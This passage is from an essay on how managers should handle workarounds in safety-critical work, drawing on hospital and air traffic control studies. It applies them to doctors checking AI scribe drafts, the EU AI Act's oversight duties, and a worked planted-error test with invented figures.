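A tolerated practice can also change unnoticed. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, cites the view that violations can push work toward or past its safety limits once they become routine. But *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024), which tracked ten workarounds in healthcare, found that some stayed stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. Workers seemed to adopt them out of individual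 need rather than by copying whoever discovered them.

That last finding makes rapid spread look less likely than it did in Molleman and colleagues' experiment with the bright squares. *'Broken hospital windows'* (Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite, 2018) discusses a related idea from criminology, that visible disorder encourages more disorder, but presents its use in hospitals as a matter for debate and further study. A manager can't assume that a tolerated workaround will or won't spread.

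Leaving a workaround alone may also make the original problem worse. In *When workarounds aggravate misfits in the use of electronic health record systems*, Van Offenbeek, Vos and colleagues describe how some workarounds in two Dutch hospitals widened the mismatch between the records system and the work. Something similar could happen if doctors shorten an AI scribe's long drafts every evening instead of complaining to the vendor.

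Tolerating an informal practice is defensible if someone has reviewed it, decided that it can continue for now, and agreed to review it again. If a clinic's manager can't say who would notice the practice going wrong, the clinic is neglecting it.

### Formalizing a workaround

A good informal check may exist only in one person's habits. When the doctor goes on holiday, the colleague who fills in doesn't know about the jotted words. Writing the check into procedure lets other people learn it and gives the clinic a reason to tell them when a change to the scribe might affect it. It also protects the doctor, who would no longer be breaking a rule by making a sensible check.

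But a check can lose its value once it becomes compulsory. Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, cite research in which workers treated hazard assessments as something to "tick & flick" rather than as an aid to decisions. On the Dutch ward, for example, a second nurse was supposed to confirm that certain drugs went to the right patient at the right time. Sometimes the second nurse just supplied a personal code so the first could sign off the order, and the ward's records would have shown two nurses checking when only one had.

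Nurses in the Australian study did much the same, partly out of courtesy. One felt that a colleague who signed without watching was showing respect for her competence. A compulsory check can feel like an accusation, and people who have to keep working together will be tempted to skip it. It is easier to require a second signature than an independent check, but Debono and colleagues also cite research showing that bedside double-checks add little safety unless the two nurses check independently.

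Our clinic could easily make this mistake with the jotted words by requiring them for every visit. Some doctors would then write them in the evening with the scribe's draft open. The page would look the same, but the words would no longer be an independent check on the scribe.

Formalizing can also give official approval to a bad practice, as NASA's flight reviews did when each approval became evidence for the next. If the clinic permitted skimming because 300 skimmed notes had produced no complaints, a later manager could easily mistake the policy for proof that someone had tested skimming.

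### A very temporary instruction

Even a sensible reminder can do harm when managers make it mandatory. *A very temporary operating instruction*, by Foster, Plant and Stanton, describes a case at NATS, a British air traffic control company.

Near an airport, pilots set their altimeters to the local air pressure. Above 6,000 feet around London, they switch to a standard setting so that all aircraft measure height the same way. If the local pressure is low and a crew forgets to switch, the aircraft flies higher than the controller instructed. This happened during a storm on 28 October 2013, when a crew climbed toward another aircraft that was supposed to be 1,000 feet above them. The two came within 1.7 nautical miles and 500 feet of each other, although the rules required at least three miles or 1,000 feet between them.

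More incidents followed that winter. In February 2014, with more low pressure forecast, managers told controllers to add the words "standard pressure setting" to climb instructions whenever the local pressure fell below a certain level. They planned a three-month trial and made the phrase mandatory to get the most out of the trial. Trained facilitators and operational experts had already assessed the change for hazards.

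Controllers filed nine reports about it within days. Many pilots hadn't read or understood the notice announcing the phrase, so controllers had to explain it over a busy radio frequency. Pilots also had to read back any pressure instruction, which took more radio time. On a poor connection, the phrase could sound like "route direct DETLING", an instruction to fly directly to a navigation point, and one aircraft turned off its route as a result. The hazard assessment had predicted extra work, but it assumed that NATS could divide the airspace among more controllers, which wasn't practical once the operation was busy.

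Controllers had also been managing the risk in their own way. When they cleared an aircraft to climb toward conflicting traffic, they sometimes added a reminder such as "altimeter setting 1013", which pilots recognized more easily. Once the phrase was mandatory, controllers could no longer choose the wording or save the reminder for the flights that needed it.

NATS withdrew the instruction and later issued an advisory notice that described the controllers' own techniques as options. This was a kind of formalization that shared what experienced controllers did without requiring everyone to do it every time.

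Foster and colleagues analysed the case in hindsight, and Foster works for NATS. They don't report whether the controllers' techniques or the advisory notice reduced the number of altitude errors, so the case is much better evidence against the mandatory phrase than for what replaced it. The case also suggests that adopting an informal practice can take more effort than Beerepoot and van de Weerd expected, since someone has to find out which features make it work.

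### Redesigning the tool or the task

Redesign is often the best answer when a workaround has an obvious cause. On the Dutch ward, a medical student near the end of training logged in every morning as one of the physicians, because the student's own account allowed little more than viewing records. Policing this would have been difficult, and it would have stopped the student from doing permitted work. The hospital could instead create an account with the right permissions. (Beerepoot and van de Weerd class this as prevention because the written procedure stays the same, and reserve "redesign" for changes to the procedure. For an operator, either change removes the reason for the workaround.)

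The ward's discharge checklist needed a different fix. The software company had written it for a standard hospital, and it included so many irrelevant tasks that some nurses ignored it altogether. The ward couldn't edit the checklist. It could build a new one, but the team leader hadn't known that. A manager who considers only whether to permit or forbid a workaround may never find this kind of solution.

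Redesigning an AI tool might mean reducing how much of its output needs checking. An AI scribe could take the patient's sex from the medical record instead of inferring "he" or "she" from the conversation. A clinic could also redesign the job by booking fewer patients. Leveson's call for better handovers and records, rather than more careful nurses, is also a call for redesign.

Debono and colleagues would also remove rules that do little for safety. If two nurses can't check a drug independently, the hospital might do better to drop the second signature and save the time. They acknowledge that organizations find it hard to stop a practice that people believe is protective, even when the evidence for it is weak.

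Redesign can be slow and expensive, and a small clinic may have no influence over its vendor. A redesigned tool can also work less well than hoped, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their display for checking an AI agent's work. Managers should test a redesigned tool as carefully as the workaround it replaces.

### What the center decides and what operators decide

Provan and colleagues contrast "centralized control", in which an organization writes a plan and makes people conform to it, with "guided adaptability", in which the organization expects its plan to be incomplete and revises it as conditions change. They try to avoid a general choice between control and freedom by having guided adaptability build on centralized control rather than replace it.

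Under their scheme, the organization sets goals and a starting plan. It watches for signs that safety margins are shrinking, keeps spare people and equipment for busy periods, shares information between departments, and learns from ordinary work as well as from accidents. Operators adjust the work to each case. Safety staff spend time alongside operators and decide which adjustments to support and which to discourage. When production and safety conflict, managers have to be willing to give up some production.

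Our clinic could decide which errors are unacceptable, which notes doctors must always read in full, and how many notes a colleague will audit. Doctors could decide what to jot down, when to read more than the rule requires, and when to type a note by hand. On a forty-patient day, the clinic would move some routine appointments to the following week rather than expect everyone to read faster.

Provan and colleagues call their description of the safety role tentative because it rests on their interpretation of theory, and they report no trial of it. The scheme also specifies who should decide whether an adjustment is safe, but not how, so the people deciding would still need criteria such as independent barriers and feedback. A small clinic is unlikely to employ a safety specialist, so the decision may fall to a manager who also needs the appointments filled. Provan and colleagues recognize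 this kind of conflict and want safety staff to be independent enough to challenge managers.

Debono and colleagues propose a simpler division, adapted from hospital rules on antibiotics. Green policies would allow helpful workarounds, as long as staff deal with any harm they might cause. Orange policies would allow cautious workarounds with guidance from a senior colleague, and red policies would allow none. For an AI tool, the rule on the order in which doctors check their drafts might be green. The rule on entering a patient's true age might be orange, so that a clinician who has consulted a senior colleague could try a different age to see how the advice changes. The rule against approving an AI-drafted chemotherapy dose unread would be red.

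This would at least spare operators from guessing which rules their managers actually want followed. But the proposal is untested, and managers who fear blame may mark too many rules red. The orange category also requires a senior colleague to ask, and there may not be one when our doctor is signing notes at eight in the evening.

### What the law leaves open

An organization can't formalize every practice that works, because outside bodies set some of the rules. Legislation governed how the Australian hospitals handled controlled drugs, and the procedure required two nurses to check the order, witness the dose and sign. A hospital could drop its own double-check for other injections, but not the one for controlled drugs. NATS likewise couldn't exempt pilots from reading back pressure instructions.

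The European Union's AI Act will set limits of this kind for some AI tools. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems ("deployers") to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or overriding an output.

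Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain tools for recruitment or for deciding who receives public benefits, and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as some medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

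Many everyday tools won't count as high-risk under the Act. An AI scribe might, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, but a program that only drafts acknowledgement letters probably won't. The Act also doesn't bind a clinic in England just because it binds a similar clinic in Ireland.

Where Article 26 does apply, its effect will differ among the four kinds of workaround. An added check will rarely conflict with the provider's instructions. But if the instructions require someone to review every output, an employer that formally allows staff to skip some reviews will have documented its own breach. It would do better to ask the provider whether the instructions can change. The Act lets deployers organize their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, which leaves room for local methods of checking.

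Deployers of AI systems in general must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use these systems sensibly. Under the 2026 regulation, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Practice drafts with planted errors might be a useful part of this training.

### Whether operators will report what they do

All four responses depend on managers knowing about the workaround, and operators have reasons to keep quiet. A doctor who admits to skimming notes may supply evidence for a later complaint or lawsuit. A manager who hears this can no longer claim ignorance, so both may feel safer not discussing it.

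The two Australian hospitals show how much small details can affect this fear. At one, the software displayed an alert next to the patient's name when a drug was overdue, and staff could easily see which nurse was responsible. Formal reprimands were rare, yet nurses described the alerts as signs of personal failure and worried about looking lazy. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and a team shared responsibility for the drugs. Nurses there generally saw it as a useful reminder. The hospitals differed in other ways, so the display may not fully explain the nurses' different reactions.

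Our clinic could learn from this before it publishes a table of how long each doctor spends on each note. The figures might help a manager find a problem, but if the table named the doctors, they would also learn to leave drafts open on the screen while they did something else.

NATS had more success. Its controllers objected to the new phrase through an established reporting system, and managers withdrew it. But they were mostly reporting that a rule didn't work, which is much easier than reporting that they had broken one. The pilots in Ankersø and Nielsen's survey were much less forthcoming about their own deviations.

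Provan and colleagues want a "just culture", in which workers can use their judgment without fear of repercussions. An employer can't promise complete protection, because it doesn't control courts or professional regulators. It shouldn't offer unlimited protection either, or a doctor who signed every note unread could escape discipline by admitting it. It can promise not to punish anyone for honestly describing a practice that staff adopted in good faith, and it can have someone other than the doctor's line manager collect these accounts.

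The organization also has to act on what it hears. If the doctor explains that there isn't time to read thirty drafts and the only result is a reminder of the policy, the other doctors will learn to say nothing.

### From discovery to a review date

A manager could deal with a newly discovered practice in five steps:

1. Find out what people are doing, by watching and asking as well as by looking at records.
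2. Learn what obstacle the practice gets past.
3. Test it with planted errors, an audit of real work, or both.
4. Choose a response, which may differ for different parts of the practice.
5. Name someone to own the decision, and set a review date and the events that would bring the review forward.

The doctor's comparison with the jotted words can serve as an example, with invented figures.

The manager notices that doctors sign some notes within a minute. The signing times give the manager a place to start but don't prove that anyone is skimming, so the manager spends an evening with one of the doctors and asks what happens at each step and why. In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues similarly used a mix of methods to detect nurses' workarounds in a Dutch hospital, whereas earlier research had relied on observation and interviews.

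Reminding the doctor to read every draft in full would not help, because there isn't enough time. A full reading takes about three minutes, so thirty drafts would take 90 minutes, and the doctor has 45. Reading ten complicated notes in full takes 30 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes for the other twenty, or 45 seconds each.

For the test, the clinic's five doctors each watch eight short recorded consultations and jot down words as they normally would. That evening they review the drafts, checking four against the words they jotted down and reading the other four in full without those words. Each draft contains a changed dose, a missing symptom and an invented allergy, so each method is tested on 20 errors of each kind.

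| Planted error (invented results) | Caught by comparison | Caught by full reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changed dose | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Missing symptom | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Invented allergy | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| All errors | 33 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The totals are similar, but the two methods miss different errors, so a manager who saw only the totals might mistakenly conclude that the quicker method is just as good. Comparison misses nearly all the invented allergies because the doctors had written nothing about them. Full reading misses most of the omitted symptoms because by evening the doctors have forgotten what the patient mentioned. The clinic's official rule is therefore weaker than everyone assumed, and the workaround has a serious gap.

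These results are limited because doctors who know they are being tested will read more carefully than usual, and three errors in every draft would soon make anyone suspicious. The test also doesn't measure how often the scribe makes each mistake in real notes. To measure that, the clinic needs to audit a random sample of signed notes against their recordings.

The manager can respond to each part of the practice separately. The clinic formalizes the comparison for doses and symptoms, but lets doctors decide what to jot down and when a visit is too simple to need it. It also explains why the jotted words must come before the draft. It asks the vendor to fill in allergies from the patient's existing record and highlight any new one for the doctor to confirm. Until the vendor makes that change, doctors read the allergy section of every draft. This takes about ten seconds per note, or a little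 over three minutes for the twenty routine notes. The clinic forbids signing a note without any check and still requires a full reading for complicated visits.

One of the doctors takes responsibility for the new procedure and agrees to review it in three months. A model update, a new group of patients or a serious error in the audit would bring the review forward. A lasting rise in appointments would too, because the 45 minutes would no longer be enough.

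An updated model may make new kinds of mistakes, so repeating the test with the old planted errors wouldn't be enough. The clinic should first audit a fresh sample of real notes. If it finds a new kind of error, it should plant that error in the practice drafts and test the doctors' checks again.
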